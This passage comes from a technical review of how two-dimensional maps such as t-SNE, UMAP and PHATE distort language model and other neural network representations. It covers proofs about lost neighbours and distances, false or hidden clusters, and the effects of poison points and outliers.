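| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Probe tested on an unseen framing | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Classifier using only the words of the prompt | 0.89 to 0.94 |

The shuffled labels show that the probe isn't just fitting noise. The word-based classifier, which has no access to the model, predicts much of the behaviour from the wording of the prompt. Bedoui and colleagues argue that some of the signal in the vectors goes beyond wording, because the probe still works on an unseen framing. But they describe that test only for the probes, so a word-based classifier might pass it too. The probes' accuracies are also lower when broken down by depth, mostly between 0.52 and 0.69. Since the vectors come from the end of the response, a probe may be detecting what the model has just written rather than what led the model to write it.

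Bedoui and colleagues also computed the average difference between the vectors for the two types of response and subtracted it from each model's activations as the model generated text. Subtracting a moderate amount reduced over-interpretation in several models, especially Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, but subtracting more partly reversed the effect in some. They tested only 50 prompts per model and call the evidence preliminary.

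The PCA maps appear in an appendix. In Phi-3.5-mini, the documentation prompts form a fairly isolated cluster, while the institutional and role framings overlap. The paper calls the maps "exploratory qualitative analyses" and says readers should interpret them cautiously. That caution is justified because the isolated cluster could reflect a change of grammatical person or style. The example documentation prompt begins "Patient reports", while the other examples are in the first person. The paper's argument would be just as strong without the maps, whereas Gong's study has almost no evidence besides its maps.

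### From activation atlases to maps of features

Researchers also use maps to discover what a model represents. An early example is the 2019 activation atlas, which maps activations inside an image classifier. To make one, researchers collect activations from a million images, arrange them in two dimensions with UMAP or t-SNE, and divide the map into a grid. They average the activations in each cell and generate an image that would produce that average. A viewer can then scan the whole layer and see regions of fur, water, fruit or text.

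A version of the atlas that compared grey whales with great white sharks contained a picture resembling the stitching on a baseball, which suggested that the network confused red stitching with a shark's mouth. To test this, the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. Across all the patches they tried in this way, about two in five images changed to the intended class.

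Maps of language models often plot the features of a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic published a UMAP layout of the features of a one-layer model in 2023. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They published an interactive UMAP for exploring the features, but measured closeness by the cosine similarity between feature vectors.

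Near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. They also saw features split into more specific ones across the three autoencoders, with a "San Francisco" feature in the smallest becoming two in the next and eleven in the largest. These findings rest on similarities in the original space. Their description of the region around an immunology feature depends more on the map, since it follows the layout from immune disorders at the top to vaccines on one side and specific diseases on the other.

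A feature's position on a map doesn't establish what the feature does, so Templeton and colleagues tested that separately. For several features, they had another model rate how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the proposed meaning, and checked whether changing the feature's activation changed the model's behaviour. They also found that a model can know a concept that has no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in the largest autoencoder. A concept's absence from a feature map is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

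### Recent tools for browsing features

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser for features of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers. The feature set it uses has about 65,000 features per layer. The user chooses a list of concepts, such as animals or foods, and the tool retrieves features with matching descriptions. It shows them in a UMAP plot beside a graph built in the original space. To build the graph, the tool covers the features with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature.

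The graph can expose errors in the UMAP layout. Two features related to music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP placed them far apart. In the middle layers, UMAP drew two large clusters where the graph showed many smaller ones. However, the graph also depends on its settings. By default, the tool shrinks the balls until each holds at most five features, which makes small groups more likely. Yan and colleagues also found a node containing "sugar", "honey" and "bee" between the food and animal features, a connection that a user might not think to search for.

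Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used UMAP to help compare two versions of a classifier that detects suicidal ideation in Reddit posts. One was trained on real posts, and the other on a mix of real posts and synthetic ones about underrepresented topics, such as immigration and financial crisis. Each point on their maps is a feature direction, labelled with the topic that activates it most on average. Even a feature that responds almost equally to all topics is labelled with just one, so the labels can make features look more specialised than they are.

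Ghanadian and colleagues describe UMAP's role as "primarily exploratory and qualitative" and measure separation without it. For each topic, they average the feature activations over posts on that topic and over unrelated posts, then compute the cosine distance between the two averages. They report that the synthetic posts made the underrepresented topics more distinct. The cosine distance is better evidence of separation than a gap on the map, although comparing averages doesn't show how much the individual posts overlap.

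Some feature maps are built from written descriptions of the features rather than from the network's own geometry. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool that maps 36,864 features from one layer of the small language model SmolLM2. Another language model, GPT5-mini, wrote a short description of each feature from the 16 contexts that activate it most. An embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors, and a hierarchical version of UMAP arranged those vectors. Two features lie close together on the map if their descriptions are similar, even if they point in unrelated directions inside SmolLM2.

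That may be what a user wants for browsing. The top level shows a few representative features, and selecting one opens a more detailed map of the features around it. Marcílio-Jr and Eler went from a broad punctuation cluster to a rare feature for dashes and list markers this way. They suggest looking for rare features among points far from any dense group, but such points can also vary from run to run, as the LLaMa outliers did.

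The map also contains a group of features described as responding to double angle brackets. The contexts given to GPT5-mini marked the word that activated the feature with double angle brackets, so some of these descriptions probably refer to the marking and not to anything SmolLM2 read. A user can check such a group by reading the original texts without the marking. If the features still seem to belong together, the user can then compare their directions in the original space and test whether they activate on new texts that fit the description.

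## What must any two-dimensional map lose?

Changing the method or its settings can remove some of the distortions described so far, but others follow from the geometry of the plane, and no method can avoid them. Two short proofs show limits on what a two-dimensional map can preserve, one for distances and one for neighbours.

### Equal distances

A plane can hold at most three points that are all the same distance apart. If points A and B are one unit apart, any point one unit from both must lie where the circles of radius 1 around A and B cross. The circles cross at only two points, one on each side of the line through A and B. These are 1.73 units apart, so only one of them can join A and B in an equidistant set. A space of d dimensions can hold up to d + 1 equidistant points, so a layer with 4,096 numbers can hold 4,097 equidistant representations.

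The best flat drawing of four equidistant points is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. The error grows with the number of points. Suppose a map has n points, with the closest pair 1 apart and the farthest pair D apart. Draw a disc of radius ½ around each point. The discs don't overlap, and they all fit inside a disc of radius D + ½ around any one of the points, so comparing areas shows that n/4 is at most (D + ½)². For n = 10,000, D is at least 49.5, so any map of 10,000 equally different inputs must place some pair at least 49.5 times as far apart as another.

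Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, looked for this effect in measurements of mouse embryo cells. They found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which all the distances between cells were about equal. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way. Across two single-cell datasets, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group was 4 to 200 times as high on the map as in the original data.

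### Six neighbours

t-SNE and UMAP don't try to match distances, so the first proof matters less to them. The second concerns neighbours. Suppose we want neighbours to lie closer than some distance r on the map, and all other pairs to lie at least r apart. Take a point with six neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other. Any two of the six form a triangle with the central point. The side between them is at least r, and the other two sides are shorter than r. The largest angle of a triangle is opposite its longest side, so the angle at the centre is the largest of the three and must exceed 60 degrees. Six such angles would add up to more than 360 degrees, so the drawing is impossible. Five neighbours fit, at 72 degrees each.

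Three dimensions are enough for this arrangement. The central point is at the origin, and the six others are one unit away from it, in both directions along each axis. Each of the six is then at least 1.41 units from the other five.

### Why high dimensions produce the hard cases

Exactly equidistant points are rare in practice, but points drawn at random in many dimensions are nearly equidistant. If the coordinates of two points all come independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, each coordinate adds 2 to their squared distance on average, so in d dimensions the distance is about √(2d). The random variation in the coordinates largely cancels, and the standard deviation of the distance stays near 1 however large d becomes.

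| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 42% |
| 20 | 6.2 | 16% |
| 300 | 24.5 | 4% |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 1% |

This is called concentration of distances. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) illustrate it in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions, all of which are at least 20. Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise can change which point that is.

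Concentration can also create hubs, which are points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In 300 dimensions, a typical point in the Gaussian cloud is only about 17 from the centre but about 24.5 from other points. A point somewhat nearer the centre than most can therefore be a close neighbour of much of the dataset without resembling any of it.

Nielsen and colleagues studied five language models using 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections. They call a point a hub if it is among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. When they compared the models' representations with one another using standard distance measures, they generally found hubs, although the distances were not always concentrated.

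No flat map can reproduce a hub of this size. If we divide the plane around the hub into six wedges of 60 degrees, each wedge can contain at most ten points that have the hub among their ten nearest neighbours. The one farthest from the hub is closer to each of the others than to the hub, so there can be at most nine others. The map can therefore contain at most 60 such points, well short of 100.

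### Does low intrinsic dimension help?

Distances concentrate because the points vary in many independent directions. If representations lie near a surface with few dimensions, storing each one as a long list of numbers does not by itself make distances concentrate. Researchers therefore estimate the number of dimensions of that surface, called the intrinsic dimension.

TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In higher dimensions, the number of points within a small radius grows faster as the radius increases, so the second neighbour is only slightly farther away than the first. The median ratio is about 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.007 in 100.

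Estimates of intrinsic dimension are far below the number of coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models whose representations have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The estimate also depends on the input. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues measured it over the tokens of single prompts and found that shuffling the tokens raised it (*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

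Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these numbers don't measure the true dimension. In their simulations, the estimators fall further below the true dimension as it rises. They also prove that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next in a standard network, because each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor. But the estimates usually rise over the early layers, so they can't match the true dimension, even after correcting for a constant bias.

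For language models, they point out that the strict answer is zero, because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many inputs. That is correct but of little use for judging a map, because the formal definition describes vanishingly small scales, whereas a map arranges the points in the table.

Their distance measurements, from 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and three language models, are more relevant. Over the early layers, distances to the nearest neighbours grew by about as much as distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours, so the ratios between them moved towards 1, which raised the estimated dimension. The representations of different prompts were becoming more nearly equidistant in these layers.

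The low estimates suggest that real representations are easier to map than random points in 4,096 dimensions. But an intrinsic dimension of 20 is still far more than two, and allows 21 points to be equidistant. Even an intrinsic dimension of two isn't always low enough. The surface of a sphere is two-dimensional, but any continuous way of flattening it puts some pair of opposite points in the same place.

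### How many dimensions a neighbour graph needs

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, extend the six-neighbour problem to whole graphs. By their definition, a map α-preserves a graph if there is some distance r such that

- neighbours lie closer than r, and
- all other pairs lie at least αr apart.

At α = 1, this is the condition used in the six-neighbour proof, and a reader could recover the graph by linking every pair of points closer than r. At α = 0.5, two points that aren't neighbours may be as close as half of r, so they may be closer together than some neighbours are. Values of 2 or more are impossible for nearly all graphs, because two neighbours of the same point are always less than 2r apart.

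The definition requires nothing else of distant pairs, so it is much easier to satisfy than a requirement to preserve distances. For example, a map can easily satisfy it for a large set of equidistant points by spreading them out if none are neighbours, or by putting them all in one spot if they all are.

Graphs are hard to map when they crowd many unlinked points into a small space. Suppose a central point has m neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. The map must fit all m within r of the centre while keeping them at least αr apart. Comparing volumes, as in the disc argument, shows that at most (1 + 2/α)ᵈ of them fit in d dimensions. If α = 0.5, at most 25 points fit in a plane, and 10,000 points need at least six dimensions. The required dimension therefore grows with the logarithm of m. Snoeck and colleagues prove that almost all graphs are so crowded in this way that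 the number of dimensions they need grows with the size of the dataset.

| Graph on n points | Type of map | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| A path, a ring, or a group in which all points are neighbours | Suitable metric space, any α below 2 | A fixed number is enough |
| Almost all graphs | Any metric space, any α below 2 | Must grow like log n |
| Almost all graphs with k links per point, k fixed | Any metric space, any α below 2 | Must grow at least like log n / log log n |
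| Almost all graphs | Ordinary Euclidean space, α = 1 | At least about n/15 |
| Any graph with k links per point | Ordinary Euclidean space, α = 1 | On the order of k² log n is enough |

For 10,000 points, the fourth row gives about 670 dimensions. But "almost all graphs" refers to random graphs in which each pair of points is linked with probability one half, so each point would have about 5,000 neighbours. The graphs that t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE use are much sparser.

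The third row is closer to them, but its constants are weak. For 10,000 points with ten links each and α = 1, the formula gives a minimum doubling dimension of only 1.5. A plane counts as 3 on this measure, so the theorem doesn't rule out a flat map at this size. The six-neighbour proof does rule one out, because a random graph of this type contains only about 120 triangles on average, so nearly every point has ten neighbours that aren't neighbours of one another.

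Neighbour graphs of real data usually have many more triangles than random graphs, because two points close to a third are often close to each other. This makes them easier to draw. When points are nearly equidistant, the graph is probably more like a random one, because small differences in distance determine which points become neighbours.

Snoeck and colleagues also studied random graphs in which two points are more likely to be neighbours if they belong to the same cluster. Their minimum still grows with log n unless every pair within a cluster is linked, although it grows more slowly when the clusters are sharper. If α is above 1, it grows with log n even when every such pair is linked. This doesn't contradict earlier proofs that t-SNE can separate well-defined clusters, because a map can put every point in the right cluster and still get its neighbours wrong.

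### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

One famous result seems to promise that reducing the number of dimensions is safe. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, any n points can be moved into k dimensions with every squared distance changing by at most a fraction ε, provided that

k ≥ 12 ln n / ε²

where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is at most ½. The original number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. A million coordinates per point are no harder than a thousand.

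The lemma is useful for reducing thousands of dimensions to hundreds. For 10,000 points, the formula gives 2,764 dimensions at an error of 20% and 443 at the largest permitted error, 50%. Chari and Pachter quote 1,842 for the 20% case, which matches a version of the formula with 8 in place of 12. They describe that number as a requirement, but the lemma only guarantees that this many dimensions are enough. Larsen and Nelson, cited by Snoeck and colleagues, proved separately in 2017 that some datasets do need on the order of log n / ε² dimensions.

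With k = 2, the formula covers only a single point, even at 50% error. This is because the usual proof works by averaging over hundreds or thousands of random directions, each of which gives a very noisy estimate of a distance when the data is projected onto it. A random plane provides only two. Even after rescaling the map so that the average squared distance is right, about one pair in ten lands at less than a third of its true distance, and another one in ten at more than one and a half times its true distance.

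### What a partial map can keep

The theorems of Snoeck and colleagues apply to maps that get every link right, so a map with one misplaced point among 10,000 counts as a failure. The theorems do not show what fraction of the neighbourhoods a flat map can preserve, or whether data near a smooth surface are easier to map, which are more important questions for researchers using real maps.

The best evidence that imperfect maps can be useful comes from single-cell biology. To argue that t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary, Chari and Pachter built a method that forces any dataset into the shape of an elephant. Its maps preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within them, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced this result in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, then measured how well the maps preserved neighbours on the same three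 datasets.

| Map | Ten nearest neighbours kept | Accuracy of predicting a cell's type from its neighbours on the map |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE and UMAP | 15% to 40% | Above 90% |
| PCA and the elephant | Below 5% | Below 62% |

t-SNE and UMAP lost most of the exact neighbours but usually replaced them with cells of the same type. The type labels came from clustering the same measurements, which could have biased the comparison, but Lause and colleagues reached the same conclusion on simulated cells with known types.

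Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that researchers shouldn't use them for further calculations. But Chari and Pachter call the maps "counter-productive" for exploration, while Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then test on the original data. The neighbour results support Lause and colleagues on questions about broad groups, because a map can correctly suggest that a dataset contains several kinds of cell, or several topics of prompt, even if most of the neighbours it shows are wrong.

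The geometric limits apply to network representations as well as to cells, but the 90% accuracy may not carry over, because it depends on groups being large and distinct enough that a lost neighbour is usually replaced by another member of the same group. The exact neighbours matter for questions about individual inputs, such as whether an attacked image still lies near its clean original, and the map lost most of them in one of the tests by Ismalej and colleagues.

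## When does a map show clusters that are not in the data, or hide clusters that are?

Most of the theory on this question concerns t-SNE. Mathematicians have proved that clusters that are compact and far enough apart in the original space also appear on a t-SNE map. Readers of a map have to infer the structure of the data from the picture, which is much less safe, because t-SNE can produce the same crisp clusters whether the original groups are far apart or barely separated, and it can produce a shapeless blob from data with clear groups.

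### Clusters that t-SNE provably shows

*Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters* (Shaham and Steinerberger, 2017) gave the first proof that clusters well separated in the data stay separated in the map. The proof covers the best possible map under SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE. But *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) points out that the result is only meaningful when there are many more clusters than points per cluster, which is unrealistic.

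Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE strengthens the pull between neighbours. They assume that any two points in the same cluster have an affinity of at least 1/(10nm), where n is the number of points in the dataset and m is the number in the cluster. This minimum is a tenth of the affinity each pair would have if every point spread its affinity evenly over its own cluster. They prove that, with suitable settings, each cluster on the map then shrinks exponentially fast to a small ball. The proof doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot, although a random start makes this very unlikely.

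Arora and colleagues closed that gap by also tracking the centres of the clusters on the map. They require that no cluster is much smaller than average, and that each cluster has a number b such that

- no squared distance inside the cluster is below b/(1 + γ), and every point has at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of b;
- every squared distance to a point in another cluster is at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' b values.

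The number γ sets how much the distances inside a cluster may vary. The more they vary, the further apart the clusters must be.

Clusters can overlap heavily by ordinary standards and still meet these conditions. For round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, while a typical point is about d^(1/2) from its own centre. In 4,096 dimensions, those distances are 8 and 64. In one demonstration, t-SNE separated ten Gaussian clusters that PCA had merged, with centres half a radius apart.

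Arora and colleagues also prove that if two Gaussian clouds share a centre but one is at least 1.5 times as wide as the other, t-SNE shows the tighter one as a visible cluster. Two sets of prompts with the same average representation could therefore look like separate groups on a map because one set varies less.

### Clusters that t-SNE hides

Real data often fail to meet the conditions of these proofs. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) checked Linderman and Steinerberger's condition on two interlocking crescents, a standard test for clustering algorithms, and found that 92% of the pairs within a cluster violated it, as did 48% in a set of handwritten digits. Two points at opposite ends of a long or large cluster have almost no affinity for each other, however clear the cluster is. Yang and colleagues also found that the separation condition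 of Arora and colleagues failed on every dataset they checked, whatever the value of γ.

t-SNE can still make a good map of data that fail a condition and so fall outside the proofs. Even the digit images that Linderman and Steinerberger use as an example violate their assumption, and t-SNE separates digits well.

But Yang and colleagues also found five datasets on which t-SNE did fail.

| Data | Points | Numbers per point | t-SNE map |
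|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle records | 58,000 | 9 | One diamond made of many small pieces |
| Engine data | 126,701 | 22 | The same |
| Radar profiles of forests | 120,024 | 8,192 | The same |
| Single cells | 1,000,000 | 17 | Nearly a single ball |
| Simulated particle collisions | 11,000,000 | 28 | A "hairball" |

A plot of the table of affinities, with the points sorted by cluster, shows that the clusters exist, because most of the high affinities fall inside them. t-SNE receives these same affinities as input, so the information was lost when t-SNE drew the map.

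On the three smallest datasets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, lighter tails for the similarity curve on the map, and two other optimisation algorithms. None of these changes revealed the main clusters. The other algorithms usually found maps with a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity t-SNE minimises, but the clusters were no clearer. Stochastic cluster embedding, a different method, did show the clusters, although its maps scored worse on the t-SNE objective. Yang and colleagues conclude that the objective itself is at fault.

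The size of the clusters probably explains much of this. At a perplexity of 30, each point has a noticeable affinity for a few dozen others, and nothing in the objective holds a cluster of 20,000 points together. Keeping the exaggeration on for the whole run might help, since it tightened the clusters of digits in Böhm and colleagues' experiments, but Yang and colleagues don't report trying it. Maps of tokens can easily be as large as the map of the engine dataset. The GPT-2 passages that Ning and colleagues recorded contain 131,072 tokens, slightly more than the number of points in that dataset.

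These five maps show that t-SNE does not turn all data into clusters. Moon and colleagues' claim that it does, which is part of their argument for PHATE, is therefore too strong. A t-SNE map without large clusters is weak evidence that the data have none.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

The opposite error is harder to notice, because the map looks convincing. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace it to a simple property of the affinities. (They also proved the limits on neighbour graphs described in the previous section.)

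Recall that the affinity of point i for point j is exp(−δᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the other points. Now add a constant C to every squared distance. The numerator becomes

exp(−(δᵢⱼ² + C)/2σᵢ²) = exp(−C/2σᵢ²) × exp(−δᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²)

Every term in the denominator gains the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), so it cancels. This works for any bandwidth σᵢ, so the search for the bandwidth that gives the chosen perplexity ends at the same value. The affinities are therefore identical. After computing them, t-SNE uses only these affinities to score a map, so every arrangement of points gets the same score as before. Two runs from the same starting positions will produce the same map.

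Data with such distances exist. We can add 100 to every squared distance by giving each point a new coordinate of its own, which is √50 for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ by √50 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 to their squared distance. In a network, this would mean that every input has some detail that no other input shares, and that these details are all equally large.

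Take two clusters in which every squared distance is 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, and add 100.

| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.037 |
| t-SNE solutions | The same | The same |

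In the original data, points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. After the shift, they are only 4% further apart than points in the same cluster, and the silhouette score is close to zero. A t-SNE map can't show this difference between the datasets.

Subtracting 1 from every squared distance also leaves the affinities unchanged, and it turns each cluster into a single repeated point. The ideal map therefore shows two dots, and a silhouette score computed from it would be 1. With 21 points per cluster, the dots are 2.4 apart at a perplexity of 30 and 11 apart at a perplexity of 21. This gap doesn't depend on the distances of 1 and 3. Rescaling the data doesn't affect t-SNE either, so squared distances of 1 and 1.01 would give the same two dots with the same gap.

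Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that, for any dataset whose points are divided into groups and any chosen fraction, there is another dataset with exactly the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity but only that fraction of the original silhouette score. They prove similar results for two other measures of cluster strength, the Calinski–Harabasz and Dunn indices.

The shifted dataset is still clustered. Every point is closer to each member of its own cluster than to any member of the other, and a straight cut through the original coordinates still separates the two clusters perfectly. The silhouette score is low because it compares the separation with the overall size of the distances. So the theorem shows that we can't judge how strong a clustering is from a t-SNE map, but not that t-SNE created groups that weren't in the data.

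The exact result may also require more dimensions than a network layer has. Shifting the distances among n points can take up to n − 1 dimensions, so 10,000 inputs may need as many as 9,999, while a layer of 4,096 numbers has only 4,096. Many researchers also reduce the dimension of their vectors with PCA first, which breaks the exact equality. When Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, the maps were no longer identical but still looked similar across datasets with very different silhouette scores.

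### The same shift in PHATE's kernel

PHATE doesn't have this property, because its affinities depend on the ratio of each distance to the bandwidth. In the two-cluster example, a point's nearest neighbours are all in its own cluster, so the bandwidth equals the distance within a cluster. The distance between clusters is 3 bandwidths before the shift and 1.039 after it. With these values, the α-decaying kernel gives the following affinities.

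| α | Within a cluster | Between clusters, original data | Between clusters, after adding 100 | Within divided by between, after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.0001 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.01 | 36 |

With a Gaussian kernel (α = 2), the shift almost erases the difference between the clusters. A modest difference remains at α = 10, the value Moon and colleagues recommend. At the software's default of α = 40, a 4% difference in distance becomes a 36-fold difference in affinity, so PHATE's default kernel can also make weakly separated groups look distinct.

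This is arithmetic on the published formula, and it covers only the kernel step. PHATE then runs the random walk, takes logarithms and fits the map with MDS, and each of these steps can widen or close the gap. A researcher who sees clusters on a PHATE map at α = 40 can redraw it at α = 10. If the clusters merge, they may depend on small differences in distance.

### Impostor cells and nearly equal distances

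Bergam and colleagues built what they call an impostor dataset from real measurements of 2,638 blood cells, with 50 numbers per cell. They shrank all the squared distances between cells until the largest was tiny, added 1 to each, and used classical MDS to find points with those distances. This kept the distances in the same order, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours as before. The t-SNE map of the impostor was practically indistinguishable from the map of the real data, although the impostor dataset had a much lower silhouette score.

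The same procedure of shrinking the distances and adding 1 can bring any dataset as close as we like to one in which all the points are equally far apart. Every map that t-SNE can produce is therefore also a map of some nearly equidistant dataset, so two datasets with almost identical distances can have completely different maps.

To demonstrate this, Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all exactly 1 apart and altered the squared distances by no more than 1%. Different alterations produced very different maps, and a reader who used the maps to judge how much the points differed would be badly wrong. But they designed the alterations for this purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often chance variation produces a convincing picture.

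The risk is greatest when the distances between points are nearly equal, and Schulte and Rügamer's measurements suggest that distances become more similar in the early layers of language models. t-SNE is poorly suited to a layer whose distances are all within a few per cent of one another, which can be checked with a histogram of the distances.

In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) draw on a theoretical study by Cai and Ma to argue that early exaggeration must be kept short for weakly clustered data, or false clusters will form. The standard length is 250 steps, regardless of how clustered the data are.

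### One added point

In high dimensions, a single extra point can destroy the clusters on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one "poison" point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map hardly changed. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

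The mean does this because it is an extreme hub. It becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every point, which reduces each point's affinity to the other members of its own cluster.

The two-cluster example shows when to expect this. The original and shifted datasets have the same t-SNE solutions, but adding the mean to each makes the solutions differ. The squared distance from the mean to any point is half the average squared distance between points. In the original data that is about 2.5, more than the 1 between members of a cluster, so the mean isn't a close neighbour of any point. Adding 100 to the squared distances between points raises it to about 52, far less than the 101 now between members of a cluster, so the mean becomes every point's nearest neighbour. With 200 points per cluster and a perplexity of 30, the mean would account for about 54% of each point's affinity, and pairs within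 a cluster would have only 2.6 times the affinity of pairs in different clusters.

Bergam and colleagues prove that a dataset with no clusters and another with a silhouette score of 0.42 can have exactly the same t-SNE solutions once each dataset's mean is added to it as an extra point. Their proof covers the extreme case of a perplexity of 1, where all of a point's affinity is to its nearest neighbour.

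Researchers can create such a point by accident when they want to mark a group's average on a map of individual inputs and add that average to the table before running t-SNE. It is safer to run t-SNE on the individual inputs alone and then mark the average of their map positions, as long as readers know that this is what the mark means. The hubs that Nielsen and colleagues found in language model representations could have a similar effect without anyone adding them.

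### Outliers

t-SNE also has trouble showing that a point is far from all the others. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the widest empty strip that separates it from the rest of the data, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that on a t-SNE map of a large dataset this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the original space.

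The limit exists because t-SNE makes each point's affinities to the other points sum to 1, even if the nearest of them is a million units away, so something always attracts an outlier. If the outlier moves far away on the map, its similarity to the other points there falls almost to zero. The attraction then outweighs the repulsion and pulls it back.

The theorem alone does not make outliers hard to find, because a gap of three diameters would still be obvious. But in the experiments, the ratio on t-SNE maps seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other points. PCA roughly preserved the ratio.

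In one test, Bergam and colleagues mapped a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, each described by 30 numbers. The sample included 50 frauds, all of which counted as outliers by the researchers' measure. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary transactions, while t-SNE mixed them in. The researchers conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting outliers.

A t-SNE map is therefore a poor way to look for unusual inputs to a network. On a t-SNE map of a single passage, even the very long first-token vector of GPT-2 or LLaMA could sit beside ordinary ones. Listing each input's distance to its nearest neighbour in the original space would reveal it.

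### A test on a language model's vectors

In one experiment on neural network representations, Bergam and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. The topics form clusters on the ordinary t-SNE map. They then made two kinds of addition to the data and used the silhouette score to measure how well the original articles still grouped by topic on the map.

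| Added points | Number | Effect on the topics' silhouette score on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Poison points | 220 (about 10%) | Fell by up to half |
| Distant outliers | 1,100 (about 50%) | No deterioration |

A clustering algorithm divided the articles into two clusters. Each poison point was an average of one cluster's mean and ten randomly chosen articles, so it formed a bridge between topics. The outliers were random vectors far from all the articles.

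The result confirms that the effects occur in a real model's vectors as well as in artificial data. However, halving the score took deliberately designed poison points amounting to a tenth of the dataset, so real text vectors seem more robust than two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, where one point was enough. The outliers are as concerning as the poison, because a third of the points on the final map had nothing to do with the news and a reader could not tell this from the topic clusters.

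### What happens with UMAP

The evidence for UMAP is weaker, because Bergam and colleagues proved nothing about it and ran only a few comparisons:

- **Impostor cells.** UMAP drew much the same clusters for the real and impostor cells but put them in different positions.
- **Nearly equidistant points.** The altered versions of the 200 points gave very different UMAP maps, as they did with t-SNE.
- **Poison points.** With 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters, a single poison point affected UMAP less than t-SNE. Several of them could change the shapes of the clusters considerably.
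- **Outliers.** UMAP also drew distant outliers close to the other points. It tended to put them deep inside clusters, where t-SNE usually left them at the edge, and on the BBC articles this could make the clusters worse.

UMAP's link weights explain the first result. They depend only on how much farther away each neighbour is than the nearest one, so adding a constant to every distance would not change them. Adding a constant to every squared distance has a similar, though not identical, effect. In the two-cluster example, the UMAP graph doesn't change at all if k is smaller than the number of other points in a cluster, because all of a point's links then go to members of its own cluster at the minimum distance and have full weight before and after the shift.

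UMAP doesn't always hide outliers, as some of Ning and colleagues' LLaMa maps showed. A UMAP map can therefore show false outliers or hide real ones, so neither isolated points nor their absence is good evidence about the original space.

### When ignoring the constant helps

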